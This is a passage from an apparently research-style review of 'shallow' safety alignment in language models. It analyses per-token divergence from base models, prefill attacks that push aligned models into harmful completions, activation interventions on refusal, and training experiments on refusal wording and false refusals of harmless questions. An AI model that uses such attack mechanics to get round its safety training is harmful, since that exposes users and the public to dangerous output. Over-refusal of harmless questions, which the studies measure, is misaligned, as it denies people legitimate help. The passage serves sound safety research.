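| Base probability of each | 0.05 | about 0.003 |
| Share of the data for each | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Probability that training must add to each | 0.91 | about 0.057 |
| Total added at the first position | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Using sixteen openings instead of one cuts the push on each token to a sixteenth, which may well reduce the memorisation of any single phrase. But it doesn't reduce the total push, all of which still falls on the first position. The divergence between the trained model and its base at that position is about 2.7 with either one opening or sixteen, provided the probabilities of the non-refusing tokens shrink in proportion. If one of the sixteen had been much more probable than the others in the base model, the divergence would be larger, because training would have to even out the openings as well as make refusals more common. The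 stable rank of the refusals' first tokens would rise from 1 to 16 without changing where the model learns to refuse.

Later positions are unaffected as long as the base model can complete all sixteen openings equally well. If some are too unusual for that, training must also teach their continuations, so learning extends a little further into the reply. Openings that share a first token, such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", can also shift part of the update to the second or third token.

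The outcome is different if the new openings could equally well begin a compliant answer. Suppose every reply in the data, whether it helps or declines, starts by restating the topic, as in "You're asking how door locks work". Training would still change the model's predictions for the first few tokens to teach the restatement, but those tokens would no longer separate refusals from answers. If the base model refused 5% of the time after the restatement and 96% of the replies in the data were refusals, the 0.91 difference would fall on the first token after the restatement.

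*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in a real model. In its design, the model writes an assessment before a token that states its decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. Part of the spread probably arose because an untrained model would not normally write an assessment, but the peak moved with the decision token.

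## What token-by-token comparison with the base model shows

If training concentrates on the opening of a refusal, an aligned model should differ from its base model mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues tested this third claim in the argument by measuring the per-token divergence between the two models on a fixed set of replies. These were harmful answers to each HEx-PHI instruction, written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo from earlier work on fine-tuning attacks.

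"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" found that the aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B diverged from their base models much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. The paper concluded that current aligned models probably rely on the shortcut of making a few refusal openings more likely.

The paper calls this pattern shallow safety alignment. The opposite, deep safety alignment, would let a model recover after starting a harmful answer. Attackers had exploited the pattern before the paper named it. The paper offers the pattern as a common explanation for several kinds of attack, but not all.

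### What harmful answers reveal as test text

The choice of test text does not affect the comparison at the first position, because neither model has been given any of the reply yet. From the second position on, both models are predicting from the words of a harmful answer, which an aligned model would almost never write by itself. If their predictions at position 50 are nearly the same, the aligned model is about as likely as its base to continue the answer from there. An attacker who prefills a reply creates this situation, so harmful answers are a sensible choice for studying vulnerability to prefilling.

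Unsafe replies are a poor choice for finding out what training changed inside a refusal. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the researchers trained Qwen-0.5B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on reasoning traces from a larger model. Divergence from the original model, averaged over each full reply, was lower for unsafe replies than for safe ones, which they take as a sign that unsafe replies come from what the model had learned before this training. For this model, a test on unsafe text alone would understate how much the training had changed it.

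High divergence shows only that two models differ, not which is safer, as Qi and colleagues point out. In one of their experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery examples made it safer and raised its divergence from its base model at later positions in the harmful answers. In another, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples made it far less safe, and its divergence from the original chat model was highest at the first few tokens. Divergence can therefore peak early whether training has made a model safer or less safe. The recovery experiment also confirms that comparing models on harmful test answers can detect a change at later positions when training has produced one.

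### Which tokens alignment changes

In an earlier study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in mostly ordinary conversations. They gave 1,000 instructions from nine existing datasets to aligned models that always picked their most probable token. At each position in a reply, they gave the base model the same request and preceding text and checked how high it ranked the aligned model's token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

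With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. Lin and colleagues report a slightly lower shifted share, 5% to 7%, across three pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each. Two of the three aligned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, were trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, so the pattern does not depend on RLHF.

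Most of the shifted tokens set the tone or structure of a reply. Some belonged to greetings and lead-ins, such as "Thank" and "Here", and others to refusals and warnings, such as "cannot", "sorry" and "However". Factual words seldom shifted. In a reply about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length appeared at unshifted positions. The differences also shrank as the reply went on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked, on average, among the base model's top five.

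These replies came from the aligned models themselves, so harmful test answers alone do not explain the early concentration. But shifted tokens also occur later. For example, "Remember" usually introduces a closing reminder, and a change there reflects an assistant's manner more than its safety.

A token's rank can stay the same even when its probability changes a lot. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.4 and "Sure" 0.35 at the start of a reply, while the aligned model gives "I" 0.99. Lin and colleagues' method would count this position as unshifted, because "I" ranks first in both models. Yet the base model would start with something else 60% of the time, and the aligned model only 1% of the time. The divergence at this position would be about 0.86 if the tokens other than "I" kept their relative proportions. Divergence is the better measure for safety, where a small chance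 of a harmful reply matters.

### Later models and different training

Bach and colleagues found the early peak again in Llama-3.1-8B. On HEx-PHI requests, the divergence between the aligned model and its base was about 1.8 at the start of a reply and about 0.5 later.

These figures raise a problem with the claim that models differ "mainly" at the opening. Qi and colleagues describe divergence as a budget, most of which goes to the first few tokens. For replies that the aligned model generates, the average divergences at each position do add up to the total divergence between the two models' distributions over whole replies:

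total divergence = E[D₁] + E[D₂] + E[D₃] + …

Here E is the average over the aligned model's replies. Five opening tokens at 1.8 would add 9 to the sum, but 300 later tokens at 0.5 would add 150. The opening has the highest divergence per token, but the rest of a long reply can account for most of the total. The sum does not apply to answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, because the aligned model would hardly ever produce them. The 2024 profile therefore can't show how the effect of training is spread across the model's own replies.

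Much of the later divergence may be stylistic. Most of the base-favored tokens that Bach and colleagues found were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, with little harmful content among them.

Safety training can also make a model diverge from the original throughout a reply. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They first fine-tuned the models to assess a request, identify any harmful intent, explain the problem, refuse and suggest something safer. They then used reinforcement learning to reward safe reasoning and answers that agreed with it. The divergence stayed high from start to finish on safety data but very low on general data.

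This comparison isolates the effect of safety training better than the one between Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The chat version had also learned to follow instructions and talk like an assistant, so the profile reflects those changes too. Sun and colleagues started from models that could already do these things, and the low divergence on general data suggests that their training changed little besides safety behavior.

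Their result is a counterexample to any claim that safety training can only change the opening, but it does not establish that the model decides about safety throughout the reply. The training taught a fixed sequence of steps that the original model would not usually follow, and this new format alone would raise the divergence at many positions. The averages at later positions also cover only replies long enough to reach them, so if short refusals drop out, part of a curve's shape can come from the change in which replies are averaged.

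### A peak wherever a reply chooses its course

In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same early peak in the difference between aligned and unaligned models on harmless text. The peak is therefore not specific to safety, and finding one on harmful requests is weak evidence that the refusals in the training data are flawed.

A more general explanation is that the opening sets the approach for most replies. A model that has just read a question could answer at once, work through the steps, ask for clarification or decline. After a sentence or so, the reply is usually following one of these approaches, and fewer continuations make sense. Any training that changes which approach a model tends to take would then show up mostly at the start.

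Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, found that on ordinary tasks, base models disagree with their aligned versions mostly where the base model is uncertain. On school maths problems, Llama-2-70B and its chat version disagreed at more than 90% of the positions where the base model gave its most likely token a probability below 0.1. The researchers then had a small aligned model supply a word whenever the large base model was uncertain.

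One problem asks how many students did not make a basketball team if 39 girls and 4 boys tried out and 26 were called back. The base model, Llama-2-70B, was uncertain at the start and answered immediately, giving 21 instead of 17. When a smaller chat model supplied the opening "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and got it right. The first words influenced how it approached the problem, even though there was nothing to refuse.

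An early peak in divergence can appear even between two copies of the same model. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave 500 harmful requests to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. They compared its predictions over its own replies with those of an identical copy that was also told to behave safely. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and faded after position 30.

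The two copies had the same parameters, so they did not differ in training. Changing the model's goal through an instruction was enough to produce an early peak. However, Qwen3 had already gone through instruction training, where it might have learned to respond to such an instruction mainly at the start of a reply. Repeating the test on a base model would help settle this, though a base model may not follow the instruction reliably.

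Fu and colleagues also separated the effect of a token's position from that of the token itself. Words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", had much higher divergence than their position alone would predict, as did layout markers such as "Title". An early peak in a position-by-position profile may therefore partly reflect which kinds of words tend to come first. This is consistent with *ShallowDefend*, where the peak was near the token that expressed the model's decision.

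An attacker can still exploit a shallow model if it settles on refusal at the opening and cannot reverse that choice later, whether or not other choices happen at the same place. The general explanation mainly weakens the link to stock phrases, because it predicts an early peak even for a model whose training refusals all used different words.

### Decisive tokens behind a low average

Safety training can affect later parts of a reply even if the divergence there is low. Suppose at every position in a harmful answer, the aligned model has a 1% chance of switching to a refusal, while the base model's chance is 0.01%. The divergence at each position is then only about 0.04. Yet over 100 tokens, the aligned model would switch 63% of the time and the base model about 1%.

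The same average could also arise if each harmful answer contained a single point where the aligned model strongly favours stopping, with a divergence of 4 there and almost none elsewhere. If those points were spread evenly over 100 positions, the average at each position would again be 0.04. In both cases the profile would look nearly flat, at a value far below the 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured late in the reply.

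Their experiment with exaggerated differences suggests that this concern is real, since it revealed a weak preference for safe continuations after the opening.

A few tokens can have large effects in ordinary tasks too. The method in *Nudging* changes only about 10% of the tokens in a reply. On puzzles that involve joining the last letters of words, Gemma-2-27B alone solved 6.7% and the small aligned model alone solved 4.7%. When the small model supplied occasional words, the large one solved 86%. An average that weighted all tokens equally would show little about which words caused the improvement.

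Much of the divergence has no obvious bearing on safety. *EOPSA* (2026) sorts the tokens on which a model in training diverged from a safer teacher model. Tokens that the paper classes as critical to safety, such as those that mark a turn in the reply or name a risk, made up 29.0% of the total and accounted for 48.3% of the divergence. They diverged about 2.3 times as much on average as function words and other stylistic tokens, which accounted for the remaining 51.7% because there were more of them.

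*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a way to look for important tokens directly. An aligned model first writes full answers to harmful requests. The researchers then compare the probabilities that this model and its base model assign to each token in those answers, and treat the tokens with the largest gaps as safety tokens. This can find a token that averaging by position would hide. A large gap suggests that a token matters but does not prove it, since a polite phrase may have one too. To find out whether a token affects the outcome, a researcher has to change it and let the model continue.

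### Separating repeated wording from an early decision

One would expect an early peak if the model had memorised a stock opening, but also if it had learned to decide at the first token whether to refuse, whatever words it then used. The shape of a single profile can't distinguish these two explanations.

Some of the ambiguity comes from the divergence itself, which combines a change in how often a model refuses with a change in how it words its refusals. Suppose every possible first token clearly belongs either to a refusal or to some other kind of reply. Let r be the total probability that the aligned model gives to the refusing tokens, and s the total that the base model gives them. The divergence at the first position is then

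D₁ = r ln(r/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − s)) + rW + (1 − r)V

The first two terms measure the change in the decision. W is the divergence between the two models' choices among refusing tokens, and V is the corresponding divergence for the remaining tokens.

In the earlier example with sixteen equally likely refusal openings, training changed only how often the model refused, so W and V were both zero and the divergence was about 2.7. If the trained model used just one of the sixteen, W would be ln 16, or about 2.8, and the peak divergence would double to about 5.4, even though the model would begin a refusal at the first token just as often.

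A lower peak after training on varied wording might therefore mean only that the model spreads the same decision over more possible first words, not that it has learned to decide later. Real first tokens are also harder to sort than this example assumes, because a token such as "I" can begin either a refusal or a compliant reply. A researcher could handle this by sampling many continuations of each first token and estimating how often they end in a refusal.

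A controlled comparison would train two copies of one base model on the same harmful prompts, with the same rationales and training settings. The training refusals for one copy would all open with the same phrase, while those for the other would open in many different ways. Researchers would then compare each copy with the base model token by token on the same fixed replies, preferably both refusals and harmful answers. At the first few tokens, they would separate changes in whether the model refuses from changes in how it words a refusal. Training each copy several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

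If stock phrases cause shallow alignment, the copy trained on varied openings should change its decision less at the first tokens than the copy trained on stock phrases, or show a larger safety-related change deep in the harmful answers. If early decisions have some other cause, the two copies should differ mostly in wording, and their divergence from the base model late in the answers should be about the same. A third copy, trained on refusals with the same wording that begin only after some neutral text, would show the effect of changing only the refusal's position.

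Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Kim and Kim come closest. They compared models trained on 15 handwritten refusal sentences with models trained on a standard one, keeping the rationales and training settings the same, and measured how often the models complied with harmful and harmless requests. Those rates describe how the models behave when they write their own replies, but they don't show where in a reply the two kinds of training changed the models' predictions.

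## What prefilling shows about where refusal is decided

Prefilling lets researchers test the argument's fourth claim, that safety fails when something bypasses the reply's opening. It can also reveal later tokens that decide whether the model refuses, even when an average divergence hides them, because those tokens would lower the attack success rate.

For each HEx-PHI request, Qi and colleagues began the reply with the first k tokens of a harmful answer from GPT-3.5-Turbo and had the aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B generate the rest. As k increased, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. The models and requests stayed the same, so the prefilled text must have caused the rise.

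The curve is less informative about exactly how many tokens these models take to settle on refusal. Fixing more tokens takes a model further past its usual refusal, but also gives it more of a harmful answer to build on. A low rate after one token also doesn't show that the model can recover from a bad start, because a first token such as "I" or "The" can still lead to a refusal.

Some protection may also remain after a reply's opening. The base versions of the two models gave harmful replies more than two-thirds of the time even without prefilling, so an aligned model whose rate of harmful replies levelled off between 50% and 60% would still be safer than its base. That would fit the weak preference for safe continuations that Bach and colleagues found by exaggerating it.

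A similar failure can occur without prefilling, when a model generates its own opening. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which sampling replies to harmful requests under many different settings had a considerable chance of producing a harmful one. They attribute this to samples that happen not to open with a refusal. If a model starts 98% of its replies with a refusal, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 50 replies will start some other way.

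### Open and hosted models

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models from six providers that anyone can download and found all of them vulnerable to prefill attacks. Companies that run their models on their own servers have more control because they can screen requests and replies with separate filters, as Struppek and colleagues point out, and can reject any request that includes the start of a reply.

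Anthropic no longer supports prefilling for some models. In October 2025, its documentation page *Prefill Claude's response* still recommended prefilling to skip preambles or enforce a format such as JSON. The feature was unavailable only with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before answering. Claude Opus 4.6, launched on February 5, 2026, does not support prefilling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Opus 4.7 seems to have the same restriction. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn, a user of the data platform Databricks, quotes an error message that the model "does not support assistant message prefill".

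The February entry gives no reason for the change, so it is not evidence that Anthropic removed prefilling for safety. Removing it blocks an easy attack without changing what the model has learned. It also prevents outside researchers from using prefilling to test whether these newer models would recover from a harmful opening. Other companies may have different rules on prefilling.

### Recognising harm while complying

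A model might comply after prefilling because it no longer detects that the request is harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this explanation on aligned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Hugging Face's SmolLM2 and Microsoft's Phi-3 families. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection, and the prefilled opening was a short agreeing phrase.

| Model | Parameters | Refusals without prefilling | Refusals with prefilling |
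|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 98% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 100% | 15% |

Phi-3-medium, which Kwon describes as heavily safety-trained, refused every request without prefilling but only 15% with it. The two largest models kept more of their refusals than the others, but two models are too few to show that size is the reason.

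Kwon counted refusals by searching replies for phrases from a fixed list. As a check, Kwon also examined longer replies that each of the four smallest models gave to 50 requests. Of the 48 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B that contained no refusal phrase, 45 were harmful. For the other three models, the harmful share of such replies was between 69% and 95%, so most replies without a refusal phrase did comply with the request.

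To test whether the models still detected harm, Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) at the last token of the request. The probe scored each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score was 0.966 for harmful requests that the model refused without prefilling, 0.975 for those it complied with after prefilling, and 0.055 for harmless requests. The requests that prefilling switched from refusal to compliance averaged between 0.91 and 0.98 across the four smallest models and 0.96 in Phi-3-medium.

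The models' design guarantees part of this result, as Kwon acknowledges. These models process text in order, so prefilling a reply can't change their activations at the end of the request. The scores do show that the models registered harm strongly in the same requests they went on to help with, but not that this information affects whether they refuse.

A second test suggests that they do use it. When Kwon used a less committal fixed opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. In a random pair of one refused request and one it complied with, the refused request has the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on which layer of the model the probe reads, compared with 50% by chance. The link is modest and the sample is small, but the request's length and number of alarming words were almost useless for predicting refusal.

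Alarming words also had only a small effect on refusal without prefilling. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all the harmful requests in Kwon's sample, whether or not they contained words associated with subjects such as weapons or drugs. SmolLM2, which refuses less often, declined 66% of the harmful requests with such words and 59% of those without. So these models have learned more than a refusal phrase and a list of words that trigger it. Their judgement is still imperfect, since Qwen2.5-1.5B also refused 59% of the harmless requests from a test set written to sound harmful.

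### Bringing refusal back

Kwon then tried to restore refusal with the agreeing opening still in place. One attempt replaced the activations at the start of the reply with the model's average activations for harmful requests. Refusals returned in nearly every case, but they also returned when the averages came from harmless requests, because the replacement had only disrupted the compliant continuation.

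Kwon derived a more specific change from the model's own refusals. It was the difference between the model's average activations early in its normal refusals of 260 harmful requests and early in its prefilled replies to the same requests. Adding that difference early in the prefilled replies to 100 other harmful requests raised refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B from about 0% to 74%, while a random change of the same size restored none. The method had little effect on harmless requests, where refusals rose from 12% to 18%. In Phi-3-mini, it restored refusals to 69%.

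Adding the difference throughout the reply worked only slightly better, at 78%, while adding it at a single position at the start restored 13%. Kwon also added the direction the probe uses to separate harmful from harmless requests. This restored refusal in 42% of replies when applied to the first half, but in only 6% when applied to the second half at double strength. Kwon concludes that the outcome depends on an early stretch of several tokens, not on the first token alone.

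However, both halves fall within a stretch of 22 tokens, including the fixed ones. A change that begins in the second half leaves at most 11 tokens for a refusal to appear, which may partly explain its weak effect. The experiment locates the effect within the first couple of dozen tokens, but it can't show what would happen hundreds of tokens into a long answer.

The 74% figure shows that the model could still refuse after an agreeing opening if something pushed it to, but not that it was close to refusing by itself. The figure also doesn't separate the decision to refuse from the words of the refusal. Half of the comparison came from replies in which the model was writing its usual refusal, so the difference may reflect which words come next as well as whether to refuse.

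### Ordinary continuation or a disabled safeguard

Prefilling might switch off a safety mechanism that would otherwise keep checking the reply. Or the agreeing text might make a compliant continuation more likely, as the opening of any text affects what follows. It would also take the place of the reply's first words, where the model's training to refuse has most of its effect.

Kwon tried to tell these apart by interfering with attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. Kwon blocked attention to the fixed opening for the first few tokens the model generated. As a control, Kwon blocked attention to other prompt tokens that had received about as much of it. The table gives the share of prefilled replies that contained harmful content.

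| Model | Nothing cut | Access to fixed opening cut | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, aligned | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depended on the fixed opening much as the aligned one did, although they had no safety training and so no trained refusal to switch off. In all three models, the same cut later in the reply had almost no effect. Kwon therefore interprets the fixed text's influence as a model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given. Safety training mainly changes what happens once that influence weakens. After the earlier cut, the aligned model refused 24% of the time, up from 3%, while the base model's answers got worse without turning into refusals.

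The same pattern appeared in the feed-forward layers, the other main component of these models. When Kwon removed the fixed opening's influence on these layers early in the reply, the probability of the compliant continuation fell by 21 percentage points in the aligned model and 25 in the base model, but neither model shifted clearly towards refusal.

A small part of the attention result seems specific to safety training. In the aligned model, 24% of the probability that the cut took from the compliant continuation went to tokens that begin a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon says this measurement can't distinguish a suppressed safety mechanism that starts working again from a learned fallback that takes over when compliance becomes less likely.

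The control with base models shows that the ordinary tendency to continue can explain most of the effect without a disabled safeguard, which is a good reason to prefer that simpler account. An aligned model could also have a safeguard that prefilling disables. The cut still left 76% of the aligned model's replies without a refusal, so much of the effect of prefilling must work in other ways.

The result was less clear in the aligned Qwen2.5-7B. Cutting access to the opening reduced harmful content to zero, compared with 23% in the control, but refusals stayed at 20%, near their starting level of 24%. Kwon ran the full set of internal tests on only two models, both under four billion parameters. Large commercial models receive heavier safety training and may behave differently.

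Prefilling works because a model ordinarily continues the text it is given. This weakness is avoidable, since training on recovery examples can teach the model to prefer a refusal after a harmful start.

### Early decisions and repeated wording

A prefilled opening replaces whatever the model would have written, so the test gives little information about whether the model's usual wording matters. Let o stand for any opening the model might choose for a harmful request x. Without an attack, the chance of a harmful reply is

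P(harm | x) = Σ P(o | x) × P(harm | x, o)

where the sum runs over all possible openings. If an attacker fixes the opening a, the chance becomes

P(harm | x, a)

The expression no longer includes P(o | x), the probability the model gives to each opening, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". A model that always uses one stock phrase and a model that uses sixteen equally often can therefore have the same rate of harmful replies after prefilling.

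Varied refusal wording could still help if it also lowered P(harm | x, a), the chance of harm after an agreeing opening. Refusals seldom follow such an opening in ordinary safety data, so the model would have to generalise beyond that data. A high attack success rate shows that the model's usual safety depended on how its reply began, and that it doesn't reliably recover after an agreeing opening. It does not show whether repeated phrases in the training data caused this dependence.

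Harmless openings also make refusals rare. Kwon gave Qwen2.5-1.5B harmful requests and started its replies with text that introduced a fun fact or agreed to write a poem. The model refused at most 7% of the time, as rarely as it did after an opening that agreed to the harmful request. But the poem opening led to no harmful instructions, while the agreeing one led to them in 47% of replies. These results fit the more general explanation of the early peak in divergence, that an opening sets the approach for any kind of reply.

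An early refusal isn't final either. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text inserted into a reply can lead a model to continue harmfully even after a long refusal. So although the opening strongly influences what follows, the model doesn't decide once at the start whether to refuse and then keep to that decision. Rewording the opening would do little about this weakness unless it also changed how the model responds to harmful text later in the reply.

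Researchers could still use prefilling to help test the role of wording by adding it to the controlled comparison of stock and varied training refusals. If the copy trained on varied refusals recovered more often from the same prefilled openings, repetition would be part of the cause. If both copies failed equally often, it would be hard to attribute the failures to stock phrases.

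## Experiments that change the wording of refusals

Two studies from 2026 test the argument's fifth claim, that more varied wording would make safety more robust, by training models on refusals that open in different ways. Kim and Kim looked mainly at false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless question. Labunets looked at an attack that suppresses refusals by editing a model's internal activations. A benefit on one measure is weak evidence of a benefit on the other, because a model can answer more harmless questions without becoming harder to attack.

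### Fifteen ways to decline

Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. In one version of the refusals, they replaced the declining sentence at the start of each reply with one of 15 they had written by hand, and left the rationale that followed unchanged. Their sentences include "Regrettably, I cannot assist with this type of request" and "That's not something I can provide guidance on".

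The tests used the harmful requests in AdvBench and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, such as where to shoot a good photo. Each cell below gives the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered, then the share of harmful AdvBench requests it complied with.

| Model | Original refusal sentence and rationale | Fifteen refusal sentences and rationale | "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | Rationale alone |
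|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% / 2% | 55% / 2% | 44% / 2% | 71% / 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% / 1% | 63% / 10% | 55% / 3% | 75% / 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% / 1% | 44% / 6% | 51% / 1% | 68% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% / 2% | 43% / 4% | 54% / 1% | 65% / 3% |

Varying the refusal wording gave Llama about half the improvement that removing the refusal sentence did, with no loss of safety on AdvBench. Mistral answered more harmless questions but also complied with ten times as many harmful requests. Gemma became less safe and did not improve on XSTest. Qwen's changes were small and could be due to chance, since the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

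Harmful replies may have risen partly because Kim and Kim had the models always pick the most probable token. Suppose a model gives fifteen refusal openings a probability of 0.056 each, or 0.84 in total, and gives "Here" 0.10. Sampling from these probabilities would produce a refusal opening 84% of the time, but always picking the most probable token would produce "Here" every time. Splitting refusals among many openings can therefore make a model comply even when most of the probability is on refusing. The same effect would raise the share of harmless questions it answers. To check for this effect, researchers could sample many replies per request or add up the probabilities of all the refusal openings.

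The two versions also differ less in variety than the paper's term "fixed" suggests. When Kim and Kim had a model tidy up the original refusals, they told it to keep the exact wording of any existing refusal sentence. One of the resulting replies starts "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide assistance with inappropriate or illegal activities", while another declines to give instructions on putting a fork in a microwave. The paper doesn't count the different openings in either version. If the handwritten sentences were spread evenly over 256 examples, each would appear about 17 times, so the varied version had a good deal of repetition too.

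Some of the original sentences also name what the user asked for, but none of the paper's handwritten examples do. This difference could have limited the varied version's performance. In a separate test, Llama answered 80% of the XSTest questions with rationales that named the requested action and 66% with rationales that only used phrases like "this kind of behavior."

### A repeated phrase without a refusal

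Kim and Kim tested whether a fixed opening causes false refusals even if it doesn't decline anything. They put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale in the safety data. In all four models, XSTest compliance fell well below the level reached by training on rationales alone. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one of the models trained with the added opening thanked the user, warned that working with pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber.

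In this training data, the phrase thanking the user appeared only before explanations of why something is wrong or dangerous. A model could learn to thank the user whenever a request looks risky and then continue with a warning. Repeating a phrase can therefore contribute to false refusals even if the phrase is harmless and contains no words of refusal.

The refusal itself seems to matter as well. Gemma and Qwen answered more harmless questions after training with this one repeated phrase than after training with fifteen different refusal sentences, while Llama and Mistral answered fewer. If repetition were the whole problem, every model should have answered more harmless questions after training with the fifteen sentences.

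In Kim and Kim's study, moving the refusal sentence generally reduced false refusals more than varying its wording did. They moved the original sentence from the start of the reply to the end, after the rationale. XSTest compliance rose to 60% in Llama and Mistral, 54% in Gemma and 61% in Qwen. AdvBench compliance stayed at 2% in Llama and Qwen, but rose from 1% to 3% in Mistral and from 1% to 2% in Gemma. Only Mistral did better on XSTest with fifteen different refusal sentences at the start, by three percentage points, but it also complied with about three times as many harmful requests.

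Training on more refusals increased false refusals when the replies contained only the refusal sentence. Llama answered 48% of the XSTest questions after training on 256 such examples, but only 16% after training on 2,048. The larger safety set also made up more of the training data, but that can't be the main reason, because compliance barely changed (71% and 70%) when the replies contained only rationales. When the replies contained a refusal sentence followed by a rationale, compliance fell only from 39% to 35%. The rationale seems to limit the increase in false refusals, perhaps because it gives the model something to learn about the particular request.

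A model can also learn to refuse harmless questions without further training, by imitating refusal sentences in its prompt. Kim and Kim gave the Llama base model a prompt with five example exchanges, three of which dealt with harmful requests. The model answered 52% of the XSTest questions when the replies to those three requests contained a refusal sentence and a rationale, and 81% when they contained only the rationale.

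### Near-certain first tokens and trigger words

Kim and Kim also measured how sure the models were of their first token, using its entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that the model starts its reply with v. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. On harmful AdvBench requests, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training with the original refusal sentence and rationale, and 1.11 after training with the rationale alone. A model that gave one token a probability of about 99.3% and another token the rest would have an entropy of 0.04. An entropy of 1.11 is about the same as that of an even choice among three tokens.

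The averages on XSTest were 0.25 and 0.84. They were much closer on ordinary instructions, at 0.62 and 0.76, so the refusal sentence had its main effect on requests that were harmful or sounded harmful. The other three models showed the same pattern.

These figures show that a model can refuse reliably without a near-certain first token, since Llama complied with 2% of AdvBench requests in both versions. The figures don't show whether the decision to refuse comes later when the first token is less certain, because rationales can start in more ways than refusal sentences can. Kim and Kim report no entropy for the models trained on fifteen sentences. It would probably be higher than with the original sentences, but that could again reflect only the more varied wording.

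To find which words in a request influenced the first token, the researchers replaced the model's representation of each input token in turn with that of blank space and measured the change in the first token's entropy. They sorted the results for 79 XSTest questions by hand. In the Llama model trained on rationales alone, the influential words were relevant to the question's meaning in 78 cases. In the model trained with refusal sentences, they were relevant in only 7, while in 48 the influence came from a risky-looking word and in 24 from words with little meaning. This fits the idea that training on refusal sentences encourages shortcuts, although a word that makes the model more certain of its first token doesn't necessarily change whether it refuses.

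In a further experiment, Kim and Kim tested for such shortcuts by creating them. They chose five words that often appear in harmful requests: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five versions of each base model, one for each word, on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version's training data, only the replies to the about 51 requests containing its word began with a refusal sentence, and the other replies gave just the rationale. They then asked each version 50 new harmless questions for each of the five words. The table gives the share that Llama answered.

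| Word in the question | Rationale alone | Refusal sentence tied to this word | Refusal sentence tied to another word (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

The difference between the last two columns shows the effect specific to each word. Compliance on "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when the refusal sentence was tied to "money", but it also fell to 42% in every version that tied the sentence to a different word. Only 6 percentage points of the drop, or three questions out of 50, are therefore specific to "money". The effects for "drug", "steal" and "shoot" were more than twice that size.

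For each of the four base models, the version trained to refuse questions containing a given word had the lowest compliance rate on those questions, or tied for the lowest. That is strong evidence that a refusal sentence can become attached to a surface feature of the request. However, the experiment was designed to make this easy, because the chosen word perfectly predicted which training replies would contain the sentence. It also didn't compare one refusal sentence with several, so it can't show whether varied wording would have weakened the attachment.

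### Jailbreaks and the missing comparison

Kim and Kim ran four more benchmarks with harder harmful requests, including some that use jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The table gives the average share of requests each model complied with.

| Model | Refusal sentence alone | Refusal sentence and rationale | Rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 21% | 20% |
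| Mistral-7B | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 16% | 15% |

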